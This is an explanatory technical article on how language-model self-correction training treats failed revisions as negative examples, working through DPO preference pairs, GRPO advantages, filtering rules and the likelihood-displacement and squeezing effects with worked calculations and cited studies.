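# What models learn when failed attempts at correction become negative examples

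## How does a failed correction become a negative example?

In research on language models, self-correction means that a model answers a problem (the draft), reads its own answer and writes a second one meant to be better (the revision). People rely on this skill when they ask a chatbot to check its work or a coding agent to fix its own bugs, and developers have spent several years trying to train models to do it. Models generate much of the training data themselves. A model writes drafts and revisions, and a scorer (a set of unit tests, an answer key or another model acting as judge) grades both. The grades determine what the next round of training encourages or discourages.

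Many revisions make an answer worse. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash 500 competition mathematics problems. Its drafts were right 52.6% of the time. After a prompt to look for a possible error and rewrite the solution, its revisions were right 41.4% of the time. A developer who collects self-generated corrections therefore also collects many failed revisions, which score below their drafts. (A revision that merely scores no better is called ineffective.) Using failed revisions as negative examples might discourage ambitious fixes, teach useful caution or teach nothing useful about revising. The effect depends a good deal on what the training pipeline does with them.

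Suppose a model writes a Python function that passes 6 of its 10 unit tests. When asked to improve the function, the model restructures it, and the new version passes 4. A pipeline can do five things with the new version.

| Use of the rewrite | Prompt during training | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Problem-only pair | The problem | Favours the draft over the rewrite |
| (b) Copy pair | The problem and the draft | Favours an unchanged copy of the draft over the rewrite |
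| (c) Sibling pair | The problem and the draft | Favours a better revision of the same draft over the rewrite |
| (d) Negative reward | Usually the problem and the draft | Makes the rewrite less likely, without a fixed partner |
| (e) Discarding | None | Leaves the rewrite out |

### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

Uses (a), (b) and (c) all turn the rewrite into half of a preference pair: one prompt with two responses, of which training raises the chosen one relative to the rejected one. A common method for training on such pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). For a single pair the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

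$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta \Delta_w - \beta \Delta_l), \qquad \Delta_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)$$

$x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to response $y$ after prompt $x$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under the reference model, which is frozen and is usually a copy of the model from before preference training. The difference $\Delta_i$, computed for both the chosen response ($i = w$) and the rejected one ($i = l$), measures how far training has raised or lowered the log-probability of that response. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. When $\beta$ is small, the probabilities have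 to move a long way before the loss falls much.

At the start of training, the model and its reference agree, so both differences are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the draft by 2 and lowers that of the rewrite by 3, the gap is 5, $\beta$ times the gap is 0.5, and the loss falls to 0.47. Lowering the draft by 1 and the rewrite by 6 gives the same gap and the same loss. The chosen response, here the draft, can therefore become less likely during training, which is called likelihood displacement.

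The test scores determine only which response is chosen and do not appear in the formula. Rafailov and colleagues show that the gradient weights each pair by how wrongly the model currently ranks the two responses. If the model ranks two pairs equally wrongly, a pair whose responses pass 6 and 4 tests gets the same weight as a pair whose responses pass 10 and 0.

The problem-only pair leaves out the earlier attempt that the rewrite was meant to correct. Training therefore treats the rewrite like any other poor first attempt at the problem, and any effect on revising is indirect, through whatever solving and revising share inside the network. Most evidence on negative examples concerns first attempts, so it also applies only indirectly to revision.

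Published pipelines that train on a model's debugging history often do the reverse, treating a later version as chosen and an earlier one as rejected. *Teaching Your Models to Understand Code via Focal Preference Alignment* (2025) describes a pipeline that runs each program against unit tests and has the model debug the failures. The final correct version is chosen, and a randomly picked earlier version is rejected. One variant of *ARIES* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a method for training models to refine their own answers, labels the last revision chosen and the first answer rejected without scoring either. That rule would make the 4-test rewrite a positive example.

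When the prompt includes the draft, the same two functions teach the model something else. In a copy pair, the chosen response repeats the draft, so training rewards leaving it alone. That is sensible when the draft is correct, but this draft fails four tests, and the pair still trains the model to return it unchanged. The loss that Zeng and colleagues published for *ARIES* includes a term of this form.

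A sibling pair needs more sampling. The model revises the same draft several times, and perhaps one of the other revisions passes 9 tests. Both halves of the pair are then attempts at change, so training favours one change over another and has no built-in preference for leaving the draft alone. *ReflectEvo* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) built pairs this way for small models. Each pair shares a question, a wrong first answer and the feedback on it. The chosen half led to a correct second answer and the rejected half to an incorrect one. In the setting that trained on these pairs, the loss covered only the "reflection", the model's written diagnosis of its error, so the negative example was the bad diagnosis, not the bad answer that followed it. Only about 14% of the reflections in the data led to a correct answer, and about 15% in coding. A draft that no sampled revision repairs yields no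 pair under this rule, so the hardest problems are probably underrepresented.

Graded scores loosen that restriction. In *Algorithm Discovery With LLMs*, Surina, Mansouri and colleagues (2025) showed a model two earlier programs with their scores and sampled several new programs from that prompt. They split the working programs into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring half and paired members of the two halves at random. They also paired programs that failed to run with ones that ran. None of the new programs were compared with the two in the prompt. By the pairing rule alone, a revision passing 5 tests could be chosen over the one passing 4 even though the draft passed 6. To avoid favoring weak programs, Surina and colleagues drop any pair whose better program scores below a moving threshold.

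### Negative reward and the group-relative advantage

Reinforcement learning works without fixed pairs. The model samples responses, each response earns a numerical reward, and training makes a response more or less likely according to its advantage, which is how far its reward lies above or below some baseline. The samples are typically on-policy, meaning that the current version of the model generated them, whereas preference pairs often come from an earlier version. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes its baseline from a group of responses to the same prompt:

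$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

$G$ is the number of responses in the group, $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, and std is the standard deviation. Every token of a response receives the same advantage. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the advantage depends entirely on how a response compares with the other responses to the same prompt.

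*MURPHY* (2025) applies the idea to code revisions. The method puts the problem, a failing program and its test results in a new prompt, then samples a group of revisions and compares them with one another. It does not prompt for revisions of programs that already pass every test, so the model is not trained to leave working code unchanged.

Suppose a pipeline of this type samples four revisions of the draft that passed 6 tests, and the revisions pass 10, 6, 4 and 0 tests. Each revision's advantage depends on whether the reward is the share of tests passed or an all-or-nothing score.

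| Tests passed | Advantage, share of tests passed | Advantage, all-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +1.39 | +1.73 |
| 6 | +0.28 | −0.58 |
| 4 | −0.28 | −0.58 |
| 0 | −1.39 | −0.58 |

Training discourages the 4-test rewrite only mildly with the graded reward, but with the all-or-nothing reward it discourages the rewrite as much as code that passes no tests. Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026) object to this feature of GRPO in *Learning from Failures*, because every failure in a group that contains a success receives the same negative advantage, however close it came to passing. If no revision in the group passes all ten tests, all four all-or-nothing rewards are zero, so the numerators are also zero and the group doesn't push the model in any direction.

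The term "negative reward" is also imprecise, because a failed correction can have a positive advantage. If the same rewrite is in a group whose members pass 4, 2, 2 and 0 tests, its advantage under the graded reward is +1.41. Training then reinforces a revision that made the program worse, because the calculation doesn't include the draft's score.

The draft's score affects training only if the reward includes it. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (Cho, Kang et al., 2025) uses the reward $R = 0.5\,r_1 + (r_2 - r_1)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the shares of tests that the draft and the revision pass. If the draft passes 60% of the tests and the revision passes 40%, the reward is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. Leaving the draft unchanged would have earned 0.3, and a full repair 0.7. Training then subtracts the average reward of the other samples and applies the result to both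 the draft and the revision, so a negative result penalizes the draft as well.

Kumar and colleagues added a bonus proportional to $r_2 - r_1$, but their rewards for code were all-or-nothing. Both versions of the function score 0, so the bonus is also 0. The rewrite therefore counts as only an ineffective revision, even though it broke two tests that used to pass. The extra penalty in the method of Ren and colleagues doesn't apply either, because it is only for revisions that turn a correct answer into an incorrect one.

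### Throwing the failure away

Many pipelines discard a failed revision. *Self-Taught Self-Correction for Small Language Models* (Moskvoretskii, Biemann and Nikishina, 2025) compares two filters. The stricter one keeps a revision only if it scores above its draft. The other also keeps revisions that leave an already correct answer correct. With either filter, the model is trained simply to imitate the revisions that were kept. *Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses one model both to refine an answer and to judge the result. When the judge does not prefer the new version, the pipeline discards it, stops refining and keeps the previous answer for training.

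Discarding failed corrections is the natural control for everything else in the table, because it shows what training achieves without negative examples. But the strict filter keeps only examples in which a change worked, so none of them shows when to stop revising. It can also leave very few examples. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues sampled one draft and one revision per question from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, no revision in the first round improved on its draft, so there was nothing to train on.

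### Measuring what changed

Kumar and colleagues supplied most of the measures that this line of research uses. First-attempt accuracy is the share of problems whose draft is right, and second-attempt accuracy is the share whose revision is right. The repair rate is the share of all problems with a wrong draft and a right revision, and the damage rate is the share of all problems with a right draft and a wrong revision. Second-attempt accuracy therefore equals first-attempt accuracy plus the repair rate minus the damage rate. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, this was 52.6% + 4.6% − 15.8% = 41.4%.

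The repair rate can be measured as a share of all problems or only of those with wrong drafts. After Kumar and colleagues trained the model with their own method, its repair rate rose from 4.6% to 5.8% of all problems. Because the trained model also wrote fewer wrong drafts, the share of those it repaired rose more, from 9.5% to 14.5%. For code, "right" in these measures means passing every test, so the fall from 6 tests to 4 counts as neither a repair nor damage.

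The attempt rate is how often the model makes a substantive change when invited to revise, which neither of the other two rates measures. Kumar and colleagues tracked a similar measure, how often the second answer differs from the first. They also measured the edit-distance ratio. Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, and the ratio divides it by the combined length of the two. Cho and colleagues found that 93% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's wrong second answers were near-copies of the first, with a ratio of 0.05 or less, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

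A large ratio does not prove that a repair is good either. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) gave models up to three more attempts at code they had failed to fix. The extra attempts raised correctness, mainly through broader changes. Precision, which drops when a model changes code that didn't need changing, mostly stayed flat or fell. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had the highest precision of the agentic systems, at only about 50%.

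### Three answers and what each predicts

If training on failed revisions discourages ambitious fixes, the model should attempt corrections less often, with the largest drop on hard cases, where the draft is wrong and repairing it takes a large change. The model would also repair fewer drafts.

When a model learns useful caution, its damage rate falls while its repair rate holds steady, because it leaves good drafts unchanged and still revises bad ones.

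The remaining possibility is that the model learns nothing useful about revising from failed revisions. The attempt, repair and damage rates should then stay roughly the same, even if the drafts improve. Problem-only pairs could easily have this result, since their prompts don't include a draft.

Second-attempt accuracy alone cannot show whether a model has become better at self-correction, because accuracy can also rise through blanket caution, which means revising less whatever the quality of the draft. Gemini 1.5 Flash's second-attempt accuracy was 41.4%, but it would have been 52.6% if the model had returned every draft unchanged. The repair rate helps distinguish blanket caution from better self-correction, because a model that returns every draft unchanged has a repair rate of zero.

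## What is the failed correction compared with?

A model trained on a preference pair learns the difference between the two responses, so what it learns depends largely on how the pair is built. Problem-only pairs contrast two answers, copy pairs contrast changing a draft with leaving it alone, and sibling pairs contrast two changes.

### The same pairs with and without a draft

One experiment comes close to isolating the effect of putting a draft in the prompt. In *Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization*, Choi, Ahmadian and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA-7B, a small open model, on 93,000 human-ranked pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They trained one copy with DPO and another with IPO, a similar method with a squared loss, using the pairs in problem-only form for both. Their own method, SRPO, used the same pairs but also placed one of the two summaries in the prompt as a draft.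 SRPO and IPO had the same $\beta$ and learning rate, so IPO is the cleaner comparison.

At test time, each model wrote a summary and then revised it up to five times, seeing its previous version each time. GPT-4 compared the results with summaries written by people. Revising improved the SRPO model's summaries but not those of the DPO and IPO models. On Reddit posts, SRPO's fourth revision scored highest. On news articles, which were not in the preference data, SRPO's lead over DPO grew from 10.5 percentage points before any revision to 15.2 after five revisions, when SRPO's win rate reached 90%.

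In this experiment, pairs with a draft made a visible difference to revising, while problem-only pairs did not. However, two-thirds of SRPO's final lead was already present in the first answer. The training data also contained no actual revisions, since the two summaries in each pair were independent first attempts, one of which the method presented as a draft. The experiment shows that a model can learn to revise from such pairs, but it doesn't test what happens when the rejected half is the model's own failed correction.

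### A loss that uses each pair in both directions

SRPO starts from a game between a drafter $\pi$ and a reviser $\pi_\dagger$:

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\pi_\dagger}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,p(y' \succ y \mid x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\dagger \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\,\big]$$

Here $y$ is the draft, $y'$ the revision, and $p(y' \succ y \mid x)$ the probability that a person prefers the revision. The KL terms measure how far each policy has moved from the reference model. The objective trains the reviser to improve on the draft and the drafter to write answers that leave little to improve. In practice, one network does both, with different prompts.

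For a given draft, the best reviser has a simple form:

$$\pi_\dagger^*(y' \mid y, x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid y, x)\; e^{\,p(y' \succ y \mid x)/\beta}$$

A copy of the draft ties with the draft, so its $p$ is 1/2. The odds of any other revision relative to copying are therefore multiplied by $e^{(p - 1/2)/\beta}$. With the $\beta$ of 0.01 used in the summarization experiments, these odds rise by a factor of about 22,000 for a revision that people prefer 60% of the time, and fall by the same factor for one that they prefer 40% of the time. The ideal reviser thus shows selective caution, changing a draft only when it has a better version to offer. This assumes that the network can tell whether its version is better.

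To turn the formula into a loss, take logarithms. For every draft and revision, $\beta$ times the gap between revising and copying should equal $p - 1/2$. A labelled pair has a winner and a loser, so $p$ is 1 or 0 and the target is 1/2 in one direction or the other. Choi and colleagues apply this twice to each pair:

$$\Big[\tfrac12 - \beta\big(\Delta(y_w \mid y_l) - \Delta(y_l \mid y_l)\big)\Big]^2 + \Big[\tfrac12 - \beta\big(\Delta(y_w \mid y_w) - \Delta(y_l \mid y_w)\big)\Big]^2$$

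$\Delta(a \mid b)$ is how much training has raised the log-probability of response $a$ when $b$ is the draft in the prompt. In the left-hand bracket, the repair term, the draft is the worse answer, and the loss falls as the model more strongly favours the better answer over a copy of the draft. In the right-hand bracket, the keeping term, the draft is the better answer, and the loss falls as the model more strongly favours returning it over producing the worse one.

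Zeng and colleagues' method, *ARIES*, uses a refinement loss with the same two terms. When a revision fails, the draft is the better answer, so the keeping term is a copy pair with the failed revision as the rejected half. The repair term puts the failed revision in the prompt and trains the model to produce the original draft. The method creates this repair example by swapping the order of the two answers; the model never made the repair itself.

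Because of the swap, a rule of never revising gains nothing. Suppose training does no more than raise the log-odds of copying over revising by $c$, whatever the draft. The keeping term becomes $(\tfrac12 - \beta c)^2$ and the repair term becomes $(\tfrac12 + \beta c)^2$. Their sum is

$$\tfrac12 + 2\beta^2c^2,$$

which is smallest when $c$ is zero. A rule of always revising does just as badly, because $c$ is then negative and its square is the same. The loss can fall below 1/2 only if the model responds differently to the two orderings.

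An appendix of the *ARIES* paper derives a second version of the loss, for the preference model behind DPO, but the final formula is printed with the sign of one term reversed from the derivation just before it. A developer who implemented the printed formula would train the model to replace good drafts with worse answers.

This protection is incomplete because both terms favour $y_w$ over $y_l$, so a model can satisfy both by ignoring the draft and getting better at writing answers like $y_w$. That would improve its second answers without making it better at finding what is wrong with a particular draft. This is a real possibility, since Ma, Tian and colleagues found in *Improving Preference Alignment of LLM with Inference-Free Self-Refinement* that a fixed instruction to refine leads models to produce answers that people or judges prefer, even when there is no initial answer to refine.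 SRPO's revision prompt is also a fairly weak request for correction, because it calls the earlier version an "example summary" and asks for a precise and concise summary of the post.

### What the two-way methods achieved

*ARIES* comes closer than SRPO to training on real corrections, because it alternates training with data collection. After each round of training, the model answers new prompts and refines each answer several times. In the main version, a reward model (a network trained to score responses) grades the results, and these grades are used to choose the answer pairs for the next round. A failed revision can therefore become the rejected answer in a pair. Zeng and colleagues combine the refinement loss with an ordinary preference loss on direct answers, using a mixing weight of 0.8 and a $\beta$ of 0.01.

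With self-refinement at test time, their version of Llama-3.1-8B reached a length-adjusted win rate of 62.3% on AlpacaEval 2, a set of open-ended instructions on which another model judges the answers. It reached 50.3% on Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, and its scores also rose on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. (A later version of the paper, *Evolving LLMs' Self-Refinement Capability via Iterative Preference Optimization*, calls the method EVOLVE.) These results show that a model can be trained on failed revisions in this form and still gain a lot from revising. They cannot show how much of the gain came from the failures, and a win rate doesn't distinguish drafts the model repaired from drafts it replaced with a better answer.

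SRPO's full loss mixes the two-way loss above with a joint loss that trains drafting and revising together. The joint loss rewards going from the worse answer to the better one and penalizes the reverse, but it has no term for copying, so it never compares a change with leaving the draft alone. In an ablation by Choi and colleagues, a model trained with only the joint loss fell short of the best performance. The two-way loss alone almost matched the best result, and giving it more weight increased the improvement over repeated revisions. Mixing the two losses did slightly better than the two-way loss alone, mostly on the news articles.

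That fits the idea that a model learns when to revise from comparisons that include copying. But the ablation also changes how much weight first answers get, so it doesn't test that idea in isolation. One published sample shows the intended behaviour. In a summary of a news story about tributes on graves, the SRPO model's first revision added the minister's reason for rejecting a petition, and the next four left the text unchanged.

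### What happens when each pair is used only once

Many pipelines would use each pair only in the order the model wrote it. They would put the draft in the prompt and train the model to favour the better of the revision and a copy of the draft. The balance between revising and keeping the draft then depends on how often the model's revisions succeed.

Kumar and colleagues measured a repair rate of 4.6% and a damage rate of 15.8% for Gemini 1.5 Flash before training. At those rates, 1,000 problems yield 46 pairs that favour revising the draft and 158 that favour keeping it. The other 796 problems yield no pair, because draft and revision are both right or both wrong.

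Now suppose that the model cannot tell good drafts from bad, so that it has to respond to all of them alike, and treat "revise" as a single action with "keep" as the only alternative. Let $u$ be $\beta$ times the change in the log-odds of revising. The total DPO loss is

$$-46\log\sigma(u) - 158\log\sigma(-u).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\sigma(u) = 46/204$, so $u = \log(46/158) \approx -1.23$. Dividing by $\beta$ gives the change in the log-odds, and training at its optimum multiplies the odds of revising by

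$$\left(\frac{46}{158}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The factor is about 0.08 at a $\beta$ of 0.5 and about 4 in a million at 0.1. A model that used to revise nine drafts in ten would revise about 43% of them in the first case and about one in 25,000 in the second. With the same data, in which pairs against revising outnumber pairs for it by roughly three to one, a small $\beta$ makes the model almost never revise. Using every pair in both directions would give 204 pairs for each side and make the factor exactly 1.

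The calculation exaggerates what happens in a real training run. "Revise" stands for an enormous number of texts, and making one bad rewrite less likely need not make all rewriting less likely. Developers also usually stop training long before the loss reaches its minimum. But the calculation gets the direction of the effect right for a model that cannot judge its own drafts, and at those rates such a model does best by never revising. Two-way pairs remove the bias against revising, but they also remove the information that this model does more harm than good when it revises.

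A model that can partly judge its drafts would learn to revise more selectively. Suppose a feature such as a skipped step in the algebra appears in 80% of the drafts the model repairs and 20% of those it damages. Drafts with the feature then yield about 37 pairs that favor revising and 32 that favor keeping the draft, so training makes revision somewhat more likely for them. The other drafts yield about 9 pairs that favor revising and 126 that favor keeping, so revision becomes rare for those. At these rates, one-way pairs encourage revision only if a feature is more than 3.4 times as common among the repaired drafts as among the damaged ones. Whether training on failures produces selective or blanket caution therefore depends partly on how well the model can already recognize its own errors.

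### The balance has shifted in some recent models

Gemini 1.5 Flash dates from 2024, and newer models can show the opposite balance. *SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models from the GPT, Grok and Gemini families on engineering decisions. In each problem, the model chose among four designs for a system that serves language models to users. It could read the code and predictions of a simulator that recommended one design, but the researchers had planted a flaw in the simulator. The flaw made the recommendation wrong in half of the problems and left it right in the rest. After choosing, the model got a second turn to review its choice, without being told whether it had been right.

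Each model worked through 58 problems three times, giving 174 pairs of choices per model. Across all thirteen models, review corrected 179 choices and introduced 50 new errors. The table shows the results of applying the one-way pairing rule to two of the models and to Gemini 1.5 Flash, again assuming that the model cannot tell good drafts from bad.

| Model | Pairs for revising | Pairs for keeping | Odds of revising multiplied by, $\beta = 0.5$ | Same, $\beta = 0.1$ |
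|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (1,000 problems) | 46 | 158 | 0.08 | 0.000004 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (174 choices) | 17 | 15 | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (174 choices) | 31 | 10 | 9.6 | 82,000 |

The rule that nearly eliminated revising would strongly encourage it if the pairs came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Failed revisions would still be in the data as negative examples, but outnumbered three to one. Hwang and colleagues did not train any models, so the table is a prediction of what the pairs would favour, not an observed effect.

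The balance also depends on which problems the developer collects. All 31 of GPT-5.6 Sol's corrections were on problems where the simulator's recommendation was wrong, and all 10 of its new errors were on problems where the recommendation was right. Both kinds of revision therefore moved away from the simulator's advice. The researchers made the advice wrong on half of the problems. If it were wrong on less than about 24% of them, and the model behaved the same way on each kind of problem, new errors would outnumber corrections and the same rule would favour keeping. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the break-even point is about 47%.

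"Revise" also means different things for different models. GPT-6 Astra made 14 corrections and one new error, and all 14 corrections restored sound recommendations that it had abandoned in its first answer. A pair from that model would reward going back to the simulator's advice, whereas a pair from GPT-5.6 Sol would reward leaving it.

These conditions also favor self-correction. The review prompt asked the model to name any limitation of the simulator it considered important, which hinted at where to look, and models could open files they had skipped the first time. GPT-5.6 Sol looked at the flawed code in only 4% of its first turns but had done so in 80% of conversations by the end. Many of its revisions therefore drew on evidence it had not read when it wrote the draft. A model rereading a mathematics solution has no unread evidence to consult, so the newer figures don't show that recent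 models revise well in general.

### Right-or-wrong and graded scores

All the counts above come from right-or-wrong scoring, where only a right draft can get worse. All 158 of Gemini 1.5 Flash's failed revisions, and all 10 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, therefore started from right answers. Preferring a copy of the draft over such a revision trains the model to leave right answers alone. A revision of a wrong draft can't score lower than the draft, though some reward schemes penalize ineffective revisions anyway. With right-or-wrong scoring, copy pairs discourage the model from fixing wrong drafts only if it fails to distinguish them from right ones.

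Graded scores remove that protection. Suppose a draft passes 6 of 10 tests because its algorithm cannot handle the remaining cases. The model writes 100 revisions that replace the algorithm. Of these, 40 pass every test, while the other 60 contain a mistake and pass only 4. With right-or-wrong scoring, the draft and the 60 flawed revisions all count as wrong, so there are 40 pairs in favour of rewriting, none against and 60 ties. If the score is the share of tests passed, the 60 ties become pairs in favour of keeping the draft. By the same calculation as before, training then multiplies the odds of rewriting by $(40/60)^{1/\beta}$, which is about 0.44 at a $\beta$ of 0.5 and 0.02 at 0.1.

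Rewriting is the better policy here because it solves the problem 40% of the time, which the draft never does, and raises the average from 6 tests to 6.4. But preference pairs don't record the size of a gain or loss, so 60 small losses outweigh 40 large gains. Combining graded scores with copy pairs therefore discourages ambitious changes that usually fail but sometimes succeed completely. A small patch that reliably gains one test would be preferred to the draft every time.

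Using the pairs in both directions stops the model from learning a general preference for copying, but it does not fix this problem, because the chosen answer in each of the 60 failures is still the old program. Training favours keeping the draft when the draft is in the prompt and going back to it when the rewrite is in the prompt, so the new algorithm is the rejected answer in both cases. *ARIES* can have the same problem when a reward model picks its pairs, because a reward model can mark down a revision of a mediocre answer as easily as a revision of a good one.

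Sibling pairs instead compare the 60 flawed rewrites with the 40 that pass every test. Both rewrites in each pair replace the algorithm, but only one contains a mistake. Training therefore favours doing the rewrite correctly, without giving any signal about whether to attempt it. When no attempt succeeds, graded scores still rank a patch that passes 7 tests above a rewrite that passes 4, so the sibling pair favours the patch. Right-or-wrong scores would produce no pair, so training would not discourage the rewrite.

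## Where does the probability go when a failed attempt is pushed down?

A model's probabilities for all responses to a given prompt add up to 1, so any probability that training removes from a failed revision must go to other responses. A negative reward doesn't specify which ones. The DPO loss includes a chosen response, but that response can lose probability too.

### An illustration with three actions

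Suppose that a model has just read its own draft and can do one of three things: keep the draft (probability 0.60), make a small fix (0.30) or attempt an ambitious fix (0.10). The numbers are invented, and a real revision consists of hundreds of successive choices of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. But models make each of those choices with the same function, the softmax. It turns a score for each option, called a logit and written $z_i$, into a probability:

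$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p_a}{\partial z_i} = \mathbf{1}[i = a] - p_i$$

The second formula shows how to change the logits to make action $a$ more likely ($\mathbf{1}[i=a]$ is 1 for action $a$ and 0 for the others). A penalty with step size $\eta$ does the opposite. It lowers the logit of $a$ by $\eta(1 - p_a)$ and raises every other logit by $\eta$ times that action's probability, so among the other actions, the logits of those that were already likely rise the most.

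A step of size 1 against the ambitious fix changes the three logits by +0.6, +0.3 and −0.9. Multiplying each probability by $e$ to the power of the change in its logit gives 1.09, 0.40 and 0.04, and dividing these by their sum gives the second row of this table.

| Penalised action | Keep the draft | Small fix | Ambitious fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Ambitious fix | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
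| Small fix | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Keeping the draft | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |

Penalising a failed ambitious fix also makes the small fix less likely, although nothing was wrong with it. The only action that becomes more likely is keeping the draft. Penalising a rare action concentrates the model's behaviour on what it already does most. If keeping the draft is penalised instead, both kinds of fix become more likely, so penalising a common action spreads the model's behaviour out.

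For small steps, an alternative $i$ gains only if

$$p_i > \sum_j p_j^2 - p_a.$$

The squared probabilities here sum to 0.46. Penalizing the ambitious fix sets the threshold at 0.36, and the small fix loses probability because it is below that. Penalizing keeping the draft makes the threshold negative, so every alternative gains probability.

The push is also larger when the penalised response has a lower probability, $p_a$. *GAW-PO* (2026) points out that the absolute changes in the logits add up to $2(1 - p_a)$ for a step of size 1, which is 1.8 for the ambitious fix and 0.8 for keeping the draft.

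On-policy sampling reduces this effect, because the model is rarely penalised for an action it rarely takes. If it attempts the ambitious fix in one sample out of ten, the average step is a tenth as large and leaves probabilities of about 0.61, 0.30 and 0.09. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the corresponding formula for training that directly minimises the probability of an error, in which the boost to each alternative is proportional to the error's probability times that alternative's probability. By contrast, a fixed preference pair appears in every pass through the data however rare the rejected response has become, although DPO gives the pair less weight as the gap between the preferred and rejected responses widens.

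Training on a pair also has a different effect from penalizing a single response. If keeping the draft is chosen and the ambitious fix rejected, the $p_i$ terms of the two gradients cancel. The logit of keeping the draft rises, that of the ambitious fix falls by the same amount, and that of the small fix does not change. After a step of size 1, the probabilities are 0.83 for keeping the draft, 0.15 for the small fix and 0.02 for the ambitious fix, so the small fix loses half its probability even though it isn't in the pair. The chosen action always gains probability in this simplified setting, where each action has its own logit. In a real network, training on one response also changes the logits of others, and the chosen response can lose probability.

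### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call the concentration of probability on the model's favourite output the "squeezing effect". For a simple softmax classifier they proved that a penalty always lowers the penalised option and always raises the most likely of the others. What happens to the rest depends on the starting distribution. They demonstrated this with 50 classes:

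- When all classes started out about equally likely, the lost probability spread evenly over the other 49.
- When the classifier favoured a few classes and the penalty hit the top one, the probability went to the other favourites and left the rest almost unchanged.
- When the penalty hit a class with a probability of about 0.00001, the top class rose sharply and all the others fell, including the other favourites.

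They then looked for the same pattern in language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, which they trained with DPO on 5,000 preference pairs from general chat data. Every kind of response they tracked became less likely during training, including the chosen responses and paraphrases of them. The probability went to the tokens that the model already ranked first, whose total log-probability rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data.

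This concentration can come with a larger drop elsewhere. Mouiche and Bahi (2026) measured this in *Gradient-Gated DPO* on Pythia-410M, a small open model. DPO lowered the log-probability of chosen responses by 11.9 and that of rejected responses by 26.4, while raising that of the top-ranked tokens by 5.9. Unrelated responses lost about 27.6, even more than the rejected ones. The gap between chosen and rejected responses still grew by 14.5, so a developer who watched only the gap would have thought training was going well.

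Mouiche and Bahi trace the harm to rejected responses that have already become very unlikely. Pushing these down further gains little and distorts the rest of the distribution. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, similarly attributes the harm to "easy negatives", which the model already ranks low. Ren and Sutherland first trained the model to imitate both the chosen and the rejected responses, so that the later penalty would fall on likely text. After four passes of DPO, two AI judges preferred this model's answers to the standard pipeline's 69% and 60% of the time. When Mouiche and Bahi tried this on Pythia-410M, chosen responses still lost 12.2. With their own method, which shrinks the penalty when a rejected response becomes improbable, chosen responses gained 1.2.

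The model writes the failed revisions itself, so they should be more probable under the model than text from other authors. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) argues that this is an advantage, because penalising the model's own errors directly suppresses its dominant mistake, while negatives from elsewhere can leave that mistake dominant. But a sampled revision can still contain tokens that the model rarely chooses. In a model that nearly always copies its draft, such as the Qwen2.5-1.5B described earlier, the token that begins a real change is probably one of these. Squeezing is strongest when the penalty falls on such a token, and here the probability goes to copying, which is already the model's most likely choice.

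### When the chosen and rejected responses are alike

Razin, Malladi and colleagues named likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (October 2024). They call it benign if the probability goes to responses as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

Both kinds appeared when they trained on a single prompt with one-token answers. They trained OLMo-1B, another small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but this hardly matters because the lost probability went to variants such as a lower-case "yes".

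The model represents each token as a vector and gives more probability to tokens whose vectors line up with its internal state. Training on a pair moves that state along the difference between the chosen token's vector and the rejected one's. Whatever the vectors for "No" and "Never" have in common cancels out. The remaining direction may have little to do with "No" and may happen to point towards "Yes", in which case "Yes" gains probability.

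For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $S_w$ be the sum of the model's internal vectors over all positions of the chosen response, and $S_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. Then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle S_w, S_l \rangle - \lVert S_w \rVert^2.$$

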